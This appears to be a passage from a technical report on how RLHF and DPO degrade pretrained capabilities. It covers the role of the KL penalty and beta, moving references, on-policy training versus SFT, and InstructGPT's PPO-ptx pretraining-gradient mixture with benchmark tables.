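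The optimal policy is thus the reference model with each response's probability reweighted by its reward. If one response scores $\beta$ points higher than another, its odds against the other are $e$ (about 2.7) times what they were under the reference model. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

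| Policy | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from reference | Mean reward if C deserves 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 2.14 | 0.03 |

The early gains in reward require little distance from the reference. Moving from the reference to $\beta=1$ adds 0.50 to the mean reward for 0.26 nats. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 adds another 0.87 but takes 1.88 more nats, so the gain per nat is only about a quarter as large.

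The last column covers the case where the reward model is wrong about C, perhaps because C is long and confident, and people would rate it 0. The true reward then rises slightly at $\beta=1$ and falls sharply as $\beta$ decreases, while the measured reward keeps rising. This is over-optimisation of the reward model, which is the reason Ouyang and colleagues gave for including the penalty. They did not introduce it to preserve benchmark scores. As expected, human ratings of their runs, which also mixed in pretraining data, were poor at $\beta=0$ and $\beta=2$ and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

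### How β enters DPO

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

It then assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction, leaving only probabilities under $\pi^*$ and the reference model. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training and maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss from the start of this report. Its $\beta$ is the same coefficient that weights the distance penalty in the penalised objective.

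The equivalence holds at the ideal optimum, which actual training may not reach. PPO measures the distance on fresh samples from the current model. DPO evaluates log ratios only on the two responses in each recorded pair, so it doesn't directly measure how far the model has moved from the reference on other responses.

The value of $\beta$ alone may also not determine how far the model moves from the reference. If 90 percent of people prefer $y_w$, the loss for that pair is lowest when $\beta$ times the gap between the two log ratios equals $\log 9$, or about 2.2, so the gap is 22 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 4.4 nats at $\beta=0.5$. But preference pairs often have only one person's judgement, as most did in InstructGPT's data, and the loss is then the same as if everyone agreed. No finite gap minimises that loss, so the final gap depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as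 on $\beta$. It is therefore risky to reuse a value of $\beta$ from another DPO recipe without checking the capability scores.

### What the penalty doesn't cover

The penalised objective is an expectation over the tuning prompts. If none of them involves translation from French, the objective does not measure how the model's translations have changed. The penalty can still protect translation indirectly, since all tasks share the same weights and a model whose responses to one kind of prompt have barely changed has often barely changed on others. But an update that changes the translations without changing the responses to the tuning prompts does not increase the penalty.

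InstructGPT's prompts covered some languages and tasks only thinly. Over 96 percent were in English. Among the customer prompts in the reward-model dataset, 45.6 percent asked the model to generate text, while 2.6 percent were closed question answering and 1.9 percent were extraction. Therefore, only a small share of the prompts on which the penalty was active resembled SQuAD and DROP, the reading-comprehension benchmarks on which the model's performance fell.

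Raising $\beta$ does not fill this gap, because the penalty still has no terms for the missing tasks. As $\beta$ grows without bound, the model returns to the reference on the tuning prompts, which undoes the preference tuning.

### Sweeps of the penalty strength

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty could remove the losses. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter model, switched off the pretraining gradients, and swept $\beta$ up to 2.0, 100 times their default. The reference in these runs was the pretrained GPT-3, the model whose scores they were trying to recover. Even at 2.0, the scores on DROP and SQuAD did not fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. They report similar results when the reference was the model at the start of PPO.

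This is good evidence that the penalty is a poor tool for restoring pretrained abilities. It is weaker evidence about the alignment tax measured from $\theta_0$, because much of the small model's loss seems to have come before PPO. On SQuAD, with worked examples in the prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 58.9, the SFT model 46.6 and the PPO model 48.1. At 175 billion parameters, the scores were 69.8, 65.9 and 52.0, so most of the drop came with PPO. This division of the drop between SFT and PPO is approximate, because the SFT models scored here had trained for longer than the ones from which PPO started. Still, a sweep would have been most informative on the 175-billion-parameter model, whose score fell sharply with PPO, and the published sweep covers only the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

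Lin and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the penalty, because their reference model, $\theta_0$, was also their baseline. They compared PPO with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger penalties partly reduced the forgetting, but averaging the weights gave a much better trade-off between reward and capability. The values of $\beta$ span only a factor of four, so the comparison doesn't show what happens without a penalty or with a very strong one.

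They also tried rejection sampling fine-tuning with a related penalty on the squared difference between the output probabilities of $\theta$ and $\theta_0$. This is a form of knowledge distillation, with the starting checkpoint as the teacher. Like the KL penalty, it lowered both the tax and the reward.

The two projects agree fairly well. The penalty prevents some of the capability loss, but each further point of capability retained lowers the reward. Values of $\beta$ should therefore be compared at equal reward, since a strongly penalised run may keep its benchmark scores by learning little.

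### Moving the reference during training

A fixed reference becomes a tighter constraint as the model improves, since each further gain has to justify the whole distance from the start. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (ICLR 2025), proposed updating the reference as training goes on. They applied this to DPO and two similar methods, with two kinds of update. A hard update replaces the reference with the current model every so many steps. A soft update blends a share $\alpha$ of the current weights into the reference:

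$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

They call these trust-region methods, because each stretch of training stays within reach of a recent model.

The formula for the optimal policy shows what a hard update does to the penalty. Suppose each stretch of training reaches its optimum before the reference is replaced. Every stretch multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $k$ stretches

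$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimal policy for a single run with strength $\beta/k$. In the example with three responses, five stretches at $\beta=1$ end at the same distribution as one run at $\beta=0.2$, with 97 percent of the probability on C. Real runs don't reach the optimum each time, and the path to a distribution can matter as well as the distribution itself. But the calculation shows that moving the reference weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original checkpoint.

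Gorbatovski and colleagues were mainly concerned with over-optimisation. They report that models trained this way still produce good responses at distances from the original reference where ordinary DPO models get worse. They also show gains in dialogue, in summarisation and on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. These tests measure how much a judge likes the responses, so they give little information on whether the models kept their skill at translation or reading comprehension. A model allowed to move further from $\theta_0$ could plausibly lose more of both. A developer who adopts a moving reference should keep a frozen copy of $\theta_0$ for measuring the tax.

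### Forgetting less without a penalty

Two groups working at the same time found that reinforcement learning can preserve old skills without a KL penalty. Both compared it with SFT on a new task and attributed the difference to on-policy data, the responses the model itself generates during training.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used SFT and reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Their reinforcement learning method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with $\beta$ set to zero. They trained dozens of models with different settings, tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between accuracy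 on the new task and scores on those benchmarks. The benchmark scores hardly changed as GRPO improved accuracy on the new task, but they fell as SFT improved it, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following checkable instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solving arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They then measured the loss in performance on the other two tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. Their SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and their GRPO runs used a penalty of $\beta=0.05$ by default. The table gives the losses for the two larger models in percentage points, with gains shown as negative losses.

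| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

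Chen and colleagues repeated the GRPO runs with $\beta=0$ to see whether the penalty explained the difference. Gains and losses were about the same as before, except when Llama models learned IFEval. That exception matters because instruction following is the closest of the three tasks to what preference tuning usually teaches.

Both groups also checked whether GRPO's way of scoring responses was responsible for the reduced forgetting. Chen and colleagues replaced it with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that doesn't compare responses to a group average. Models trained this way learned less but forgot nearly as little. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues varied both the source of the responses and whether training used incorrect ones. An on-policy method that learned only from its correct responses behaved like GRPO. SimPO, a preference loss similar to DPO but without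 a reference model, behaved like SFT when trained on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect responses from other models. The source of the responses, rather than the use of incorrect ones, therefore accounted for the difference.

The responses don't have to come from the model's latest weights. When Chen and colleagues sampled once from the initial model, kept the correct responses and trained on them for two passes, the model forgot a great deal. When they sampled again at the start of each pass, the Qwen models matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. This takes far less computation than sampling at every step. It is also close to iterative rejection sampling fine-tuning, so developers who use that method have a reason not to reuse one batch of samples for many passes.

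### Why sampling from the model helps

On-policy training can only strengthen responses that the model already gives. Suppose that in the earlier example B and C are correct and A is wrong. Raising the probabilities of B and C in proportion to how often the model samples them gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.69 nats from the reference. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other policy that is always correct is closer in this direction of the KL. Training on a supervised dataset that contains only C also gives perfect accuracy, but it moves the model 2.30 nats. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the nearest policy that always succeeds. Neural networks don't meet those conditions exactly, so the theorem helps explain a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result of any given run.

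Chen and colleagues offer a complementary account based on the direction of the divergence. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ and reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes the two by the source of their samples, which is the target distribution in SFT and the model itself in reinforcement learning. One might expect SFT to forget less, because it must cover the whole target, while reinforcement learning can settle on one part of it.

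A simulation with bell curves showed when that expectation fails. The target had an old peak for prior knowledge and a new peak for the task. When the model was a single bell curve, the SFT objective forgot slightly less than the reinforcement-learning objective, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak compared with 0.70. When the model had two peaks, the reinforcement-learning objective moved one to the new target and left the old one almost untouched, whereas the SFT objective took probability from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. A language model can respond in many ways, so the two-peaked model is probably the better analogy. When the researchers moved the new target further away, reinforcement learning began to forget too.

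### Whether distance predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the KL distance on the new task predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. The strongest supporting figure, an $R^2$ of 0.96, comes from a toy experiment and means that a fitted curve accounts for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. A three-layer network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained further on the digits alone while the researchers tracked its accuracy on clothing. In the language-model experiments the $R^2$ was 0.71, which is still a strong relationship but leaves much more of the variation unexplained. The researchers attribute the unexplained part to noise in the estimates.

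The toy experiment did allow a direct check. The researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point and used them for supervised training. The network then forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. In that setting at least, the choice of labels mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Changes in the weights were much poorer predictors of forgetting, with $R^2$ values between 0.34 and 0.58.

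Chen and colleagues tested the claim on their two smaller models and found a correlation of 0.52 between distance and forgetting ($R^2$ of about 0.27 for a linear fit). GRPO had both the smallest distances and the smallest losses, as predicted. Among the supervised runs, however, a larger distance often did not mean a larger loss. Qwen 2.5 1.5B moved 3.0 nats and lost 14.0 points elsewhere when it learned MMLU from its own earlier responses, but moved 9.2 nats and lost 11.9 points when it learned from the larger model's responses. Their calculation pools tasks whose typical distances range from under 1 nat to over 1,000, which could lower the correlation even if distance predicted forgetting well within each task. For now, distance is a useful warning sign, but measuring forgetting still requires running the benchmarks.

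The distance in this claim also runs in the opposite direction to the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues use $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and supplies the responses. The penalty uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, with responses from the tuned model. In the toy experiment the penalty's direction did nearly as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93, but the two distances can differ widely when a model stops giving its old responses. At $\beta=1$ in the three-response example, they are almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.26 nats. At $\beta=0.2$, the distance measured from the old model's responses is 4.72 nats and the penalty's is 2.14. Most of the 4.72 comes from A, which the reference model gave half the time and the tuned model almost never gives. A developer who logs only the penalty would underestimate this kind of change. Measuring the other direction takes little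 compute, because the developer samples responses from $\theta_0$ once, on a fixed set of prompts, and scores them under each new checkpoint.

### How far this carries over to preference tuning

Both groups rewarded answers that a program could check, whereas preference tuning usually relies on a learned reward. The theorem in *RL's Razor* concerns a choice among equally good policies. Such ties are common when many responses all earn a 1, but rare when a reward model gives graded scores. If A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2, the only optimal policy without a penalty is to always answer C. That policy is 2.30 nats from the reference, which is as far as a supervised dataset containing only C would have taken the model. Sampling on-policy may slow the model's movement toward that policy, but it doesn't change which policy is optimal.

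The earlier preference-tuning experiments support this caution. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO, which samples from the current model at every step, with a KL penalty, yet their largest model scored about 14 points lower on SQuAD than the SFT baseline. The rejection sampling of Lin and colleagues was also on-policy and produced a clear alignment tax.

A fixed dataset doesn't always do serious damage either. In the CapTrack experiments, DPO trained on recorded pairs but still did far less damage than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, however, SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The contrast might be because DPO uses a reference model and SimPO doesn't, but the models, data and tasks also differed.

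The case for setting $\beta$ to zero, as some recent recipes do, is therefore strongest when a program checks the answers. With a learned reward, the penalty still serves its original purpose of limiting over-optimisation. A developer who wants to drop the penalty can run the same training with and without it and compare capability scores at equal reward.

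## Mixing pretraining gradients into PPO

In PPO-ptx, each PPO update also trains the model to predict the next token in pretraining text. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT after plain PPO had damaged the model's reading comprehension and translation. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest model recovered roughly three quarters or more of what it had lost. Without examples, the recovery was less consistent. The method also doubled the training time.

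### The objective

In the notation used so far, Ouyang and colleagues maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

The first expectation is the penalised objective from the previous section. In the second, $z$ is a passage from the pretraining data, and raising its log probability is the same as lowering the pretraining loss. The passage already exists, so this term needs no sampling, reward model or reference model. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the term's weight, and $\gamma=0$ gives plain PPO.

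### One training step

Ouyang and colleagues also used pretraining text before PPO, when they made the starting checkpoint by training GPT-3 for two passes on the human demonstrations with 10 percent pretraining data mixed in. They tried 0 and 50 percent as well, and 10 percent led to the best human ratings after PPO, although the choice made little difference. The plain PPO models also started from checkpoints of this kind, so comparing PPO with PPO-ptx tests only the effect of the pretraining text used during reinforcement learning.

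With this checkpoint as the reference model, training repeats these steps:

1. The model writes responses to a batch of 512 prompts. A prompt together with its response is called an episode.
2. A reward model with 6 billion parameters scores each response, and the code subtracts the KL penalty at each token, with $\beta=0.02$. A value model of the same size predicts the reward to expect, which shows whether a response did better or worse than expected.
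3. The code splits the batch into eight minibatches of 64 episodes. For the first minibatch it computes the PPO gradient, $g_{\text{PPO}}$. PPO stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved about 20 percent in the favoured direction since the batch began.
4. It then takes pretraining passages at a ratio of eight per episode, or 512 for the minibatch, and computes the gradient of the next-token loss on them, $g_{\text{pre}}$.
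5. It multiplies $g_{\text{pre}}$ by $\gamma=27.8$, adds the result to the PPO gradient and updates the weights once:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(g_{\text{PPO}}+\gamma\,g_{\text{pre}}).$$

6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for the other seven minibatches, then samples new responses from the updated model.

The formula leaves out the rescaling done by the optimizer, Adam. A full run has 256,000 episodes, which makes about 500 batches, 4,000 updates and 2 million pretraining passages. The episodes draw on only about 31,000 different prompts, so the model sees each prompt about eight times. The passages are a random sample of GPT-3's training data.

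### How much of the loss came back

Ouyang and colleagues name four benchmarks on which PPO made the model worse than GPT-3. SQuADv2 contains questions about passages, including some that the passages do not answer. DROP also tests reading but requires some counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description, and in the WMT 2015 test it translates from French to English. SQuADv2 and DROP use the F1 score, HellaSwag uses accuracy and WMT uses BLEU.

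The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models. Zero-shot prompts, unlike few-shot ones, contain no worked examples. The last two columns show how much of PPO's loss PPO-ptx recovered, measured first from GPT-3 and then from the SFT model. For GPT-3 the share is

$$\frac{\Phi_{\text{PPO-ptx}}-\Phi_{\text{PPO}}}{\Phi_{\text{GPT-3}}-\Phi_{\text{PPO}}}.$$

| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx | Recovered, from GPT-3 | Recovered, from SFT |
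|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 101% | 129% |
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 78% | 116% |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% | 69% |
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 15% | 79% |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 191% | no loss |
| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 168% | loss of only 1 point |
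| French to English | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 76% | 120% |
| French to English | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 69% | 79% |

In few-shot evaluations, PPO-ptx matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2, exceeded it on HellaSwag, and recovered about three quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. The paper says that PPO-ptx still lags behind GPT-3 on SQuADv2, which is true of the zero-shot score but not of the few-shot score at this size.

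On zero-shot DROP, PPO-ptx recovered only 15 percent of the loss relative to GPT-3. Most of that loss came from SFT, which lowered the score from 27.5 to 15.8. PPO lowered it by less than 3 points more, and PPO-ptx recovered most of those. How well PPO-ptx appears to work therefore depends on whether it is compared with GPT-3 or the SFT model, and a developer who wanted to regain GPT-3's score would have to look at the SFT stage first.

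The SFT column only approximates the true starting checkpoint, because the SFT models in it had trained for 16 passes rather than two. Each score comes from a single trained model, whose learning rate the researchers chose using human ratings. Gaps of 10 or 18 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 69.9 and 69.8 is too small to support a conclusion.

The method's shortcomings are clearer in the smaller models. On few-shot SQuADv2, PPO-ptx raised the score from 48.1 to 58.3 at 1.3 billion parameters, close to GPT-3, and from 52.3 to 63.8 at 6 billion, above GPT-3. On zero-shot SQuADv2, the score barely changed, moving from 45.4 to 45.5 at 1.3 billion parameters and from 47.4 to 47.2 at 6 billion, while GPT-3 scored 52.0 and 58.7. On zero-shot DROP, the 6-billion-parameter model's score fell slightly, from 12.3 to 10.6.

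One explanation is that the pretraining text preserved the model's ability to learn a task from examples but did less to preserve its default way of answering. Without examples, a tuned model may use more words in its answers, which lowers F1. This is a guess, because the published scores don't separate wrong answers from wordy ones. But worked examples did not restore the plain PPO models' scores, so PPO had damaged more than their default style.

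### Which benchmarks showed a loss

Anthropic's large models, unlike OpenAI's, lost no performance on average during RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that Anthropic achieved this without mixing in pretraining gradients. At first glance, then, large models don't seem to need the method.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the tests. On the few-shot benchmarks where the largest OpenAI model had to write its answer, plain PPO lowered scores by 17.8 points on SQuADv2, 13.4 on translation, 9.4 on the conversational reading test QuAC, and 7.5 on DROP. Where the evaluation only compared the probabilities of fixed options, the losses were small or absent. Scores fell by 3.2 points on HellaSwag, did not change on a sentiment test, and rose by 9.7 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A developer who checks a tuned model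 only on multiple-choice benchmarks could easily conclude that tuning needs no pretraining text.

### Choosing γ and the amount of text

To choose $\gamma$, Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model at a range of values and measured its performance on SQuADv2 and DROP and its reward on held-out prompts. At values of about 20 and above, the model recovered its losses on both benchmarks. The reward fell as $\gamma$ rose, but only slightly at 27.8, which seemed to work at all three model sizes. The effect of $\gamma$ varied by task, and its exact value made little difference to human ratings.

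Because $\gamma$ was tuned on SQuADv2 and DROP, the recovery on those two benchmarks may slightly overstate how well the method works in general. HellaSwag and translation are a fairer test because they were not used in the sweep.

The gradient formula from the start of this report suggests why a small $\gamma$ does so little. After one combined update, the pretraining loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta)-\eta\Big(\langle g_{\text{pre}},g_{\text{PPO}}\rangle+\gamma\,\lVert g_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2\Big).$$

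The inner product is negative when PPO is damaging the model's predictions. The other term is never negative, so it always pushes the loss down. The update leaves the pretraining loss no higher than before if

$$\gamma\ \ge\ -\frac{\langle g_{\text{pre}},g_{\text{PPO}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2}.$$

For example, if the inner product is −5 and the squared length of $g_{\text{pre}}$ is 0.25, the threshold is 20. At $\gamma=5$ the loss would still rise, at three quarters of its rate at $\gamma=0$. The threshold shifts during training, and Adam's rescaling makes the formula approximate, so nobody can use it to calculate the right $\gamma$ in advance.

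The coefficient $\gamma$ might need to be so large because a model fresh from pretraining already predicts this kind of text well, so the average gradient $g_{\text{pre}}$ is probably small. A small average is also hard to estimate from a handful of passages, because their individual gradients point in different directions and the estimate is mostly noise.

Ouyang and colleagues varied the ratio of pretraining passages to episodes while holding $\gamma$ constant, which changes the precision of the pretraining gradient rather than its weight. At a ratio of 4, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout the run. At 32, preliminary experiments gave better human ratings, but training took a few times as long. They chose 8 as a compromise, although training still took twice as long as without the mixture.

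The noise in such an average shrinks with the square root of the number of passages. Going from 8 to 32 passages therefore halves the noise and quadruples the compute spent on pretraining text. A developer can detect problems with little extra compute by logging the next-token loss on a fixed set of held-out passages. If this loss rises during PPO, either $\gamma$ or the ratio is too low.

### Why it worked where a larger penalty did not

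As the previous section described, even a much stronger KL penalty did not fully restore the same model's performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data itself was critical. Mixing in that data differs from applying a penalty in at least three ways.

The most obvious explanation is that pretraining text covers more tasks than the tuning prompts do. The KL penalty acts only on the tuning prompts, few of which resembled the benchmarks. Pretraining text contains translations, question-and-answer pages, statistics and much else, so an update that damages the abilities the benchmarks test is more likely to raise the pretraining loss than the KL penalty.

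The pretraining term also differs from the KL penalty in the direction of its comparison, because it is computed on text that people wrote rather than on the tuned model's own responses. Maximising the log probability of that text is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{pretrain}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which becomes large when the model gives a very low probability to something that occurs in the data.

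The KL penalty pulls the model back towards an earlier checkpoint, weaknesses included, whereas the pretraining term has no such target and can keep improving the model. This may be why PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of plausible continuations that is close to next-token prediction.

The experiments can't separate these explanations because the sweeps changed all three things at once. Computing the penalty on pretraining passages would remove the difference in coverage but keep the pull towards the reference model.

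*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives theoretical support for mixing in old data, in a much simpler setting where the model's output distribution has two peaks, one for old behaviour and one for new. Supervised training on new data alone drives the weight on the old peak to zero. If old samples make up a share $\lambda$ of the training data, the best solution keeps exactly the weight $\lambda$ on the old peak, because the samples change the objective. PPO-ptx also adds old data to the objective, but its other term is a reward, and a language model's output distribution has far more than two peaks, so the exact result does not carry over.

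### What the mixture costs

Labelers rated the outputs of PPO and PPO-ptx about equally on prompts written for InstructGPT models. On prompts that customers had sent to the original GPT-3, which mostly weren't phrased as instructions, the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. The recovered benchmark scores therefore came with only a small loss in human preference.

The effect on truthfulness is more worrying. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues report that the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, while the other PPO models did better. The automatic scores in the appendix also allow a comparison with plain PPO. The table shows the percentage of answers judged true when the prompt included a few sample questions and answers.

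| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.2 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| 6 billion | 22.0 | 58.6 | 47.6 |
| 175 billion | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 |

In the small model, the mixture eliminated PPO's entire gain. In the largest, it lowered the score by about 4 points with this prompt, but by 33 points, from 94.4 to 61.0, when the prompt also included an instruction to decline unless certain. According to the paper's acknowledgements, the automatic scoring overstated the PPO models' gains, so the real differences may be smaller. Still, the score drops at every size, and a developer who looked only at reading comprehension and translation would miss the drop.

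A plausible cause is that web text contains the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for, and the pretraining term rewards the model for predicting them. Ouyang and colleagues warn more generally that mixing in pretraining data may make undesirable behaviour more likely if the data contains it. They suggest filtering toxic text out of the mixture or adding synthetic instructions to it.

The protection also fades with longer training, at least in the small model. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for 512,000 episodes instead of 256,000, with three random seeds, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. They found no benefit from training beyond 256,000 episodes anyway.

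That result also casts doubt on whether the small model lost most of its reading comprehension before PPO, as the published SFT scores suggest. If the PPO-ptx runs began above GPT-3, the checkpoint PPO started from had probably lost little or nothing. Most of the plain PPO model's loss would then have come during PPO, and the alignment tax measured from $\theta_0$ would be larger than the tables imply.

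The extra computation is modest next to pretraining. The 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx run took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second), compared with 4.9 for SFT and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. For a team that only does tuning, however, doubling the time of the most compute-intensive stage is a serious burden. Such a team may also lack the pretraining data. OpenAI could sample from GPT-3's training set, but a team tuning a model released without its data has to find a substitute, which may not cover the same skills.

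Mixing in pretraining gradients made PPO easier to run. In the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models, every plain PPO run with a learning rate above about $8\times10^{-6}$ diverged. With pretraining text mixed in, the results depended less on the learning rate.

### Later uses and tests

All of these measurements date from 2022 and come from GPT-3 models. The benchmarks barely measure mathematics, code or long reasoning, which developers now care about most. Other groups have since used the same mixture but published much less detail about its effect.

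The closest thing to a replication is *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), which applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of LLaMA. The researchers tuned the model with PPO on 28,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested it on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. PPO lowered the score relative to the SFT model, and PPO-ptx made the decline smaller. This is useful support for the original result because the comparison starts from the right baseline and uses a different model, language and benchmark.

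The paper reports these results only as a bar chart and does not measure how much the mixture reduced reward. The comparison is also unclear. The paper describes its main recipe, PPO-max, as including a pretraining loss, yet the chart shows PPO-max and PPO-ptx as separate models. Presumably the PPO-max model in the chart was trained without that loss.

Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) states that a KL penalty with $\beta=0.04$ was enough to counteract the tax on benchmarks such as common sense and reading comprehension, except on code and mathematics benchmarks. This conflicts with the InstructGPT results, where the penalty failed to restore reading comprehension. The Qwen researchers tie their finding to their particular reward model. Their pretrained models and tuning prompts also differed from OpenAI's, and the report gives no scores with and without the mixture, so there is no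 way to tell which difference mattered.

The two teams agree on the settings. The Qwen researchers found that the method works only with far more pretraining data than PPO data. They also found that too large a coefficient interfered with learning from the reward model. A coefficient that was too small had only a marginal effect on the tax, as the threshold for $\gamma$ would suggest.

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives quite different settings, with a pretraining loss coefficient of 0.5, a KL coefficient of 0.01 and about half as much pretraining data as PPO data. If both teams counted examples, that is one sixteenth of the InstructGPT ratio, and it goes against the Qwen advice. The method was therefore still in use two years after InstructGPT, but these settings are not evidence that so little pretraining data is enough.

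The size of $\gamma$ depends on the scale of the reward and on whether the code sums or averages the next-token loss over a passage. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, that choice alone changes the loss by a factor of 1,000. InternLM2's coefficient of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that its mixture was 56 times weaker than InstructGPT's, and anyone who adopts the method should run a new sweep rather than copy 27.8.

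How much a developer needs pretraining gradients today depends on the kind of reward. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on post-training, lists them among several regularisers used in practice. In *Lecture 10*, he writes that most of these are temporary and get "simplified away in the next model generation", but he gives no measurements for this mixture. Experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that when a program checks the answers, on-policy training can leave old skills nearly intact without a KL penalty, which weakens the case for adding pretraining text as well. With a learned reward, the InstructGPT regressions are still a reason to test for losses in written answers, and to try the mixture if they appear.

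## Replaying earlier data in DPO and rejection sampling

Developers who tune with DPO or rejection sampling can protect old skills by training on a sample of earlier data alongside the preference data. This works well in supervised fine-tuning, even when the model has to generate the earlier data itself. The evidence from preference tuning is more limited, and in one direct comparison, replay beat weight averaging on only one of three groups of benchmarks. DPO users often also add a retention term, which keeps the preferred responses probable but doesn't protect skills outside the preference data.

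### Choosing what to replay

Developers can replay pretraining text during DPO or rejection sampling by adding the same next-token loss that PPO-ptx adds to PPO. But most open models are released without their pretraining data. Pretraining text also contains few conversations in the model's chat format, so replaying it may do little to preserve abilities that SFT added, such as following instructions.

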